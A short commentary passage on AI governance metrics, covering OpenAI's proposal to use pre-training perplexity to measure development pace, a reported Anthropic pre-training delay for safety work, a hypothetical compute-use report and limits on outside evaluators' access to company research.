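In November 2026, OpenAI released figures showing how the perplexity of its models had improved in pre-training and proposed using this to measure pacing, thezvi reports in *AI #196*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. It describes the result of research, not the compute used, and nobody has to classify any jobs to calculate it. But it leaves out improvements from later training, and it depends on the developer testing its best model and reporting the score honestly.

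According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next advanced model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment. Dozens of technical staff have moved to safety-related work, and more than 100 others are due to follow. A VCAD report for those weeks would show whether the chips awaiting the pre-training run were used to serve customers or to run more capabilities experiments. If they were used for experiments, the delay could produce the software overhang that Lifland describes.

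Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. thezvi writes that the evaluators haven't received all of it, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. An auditor who had to read research code to classify it would face the same objection.
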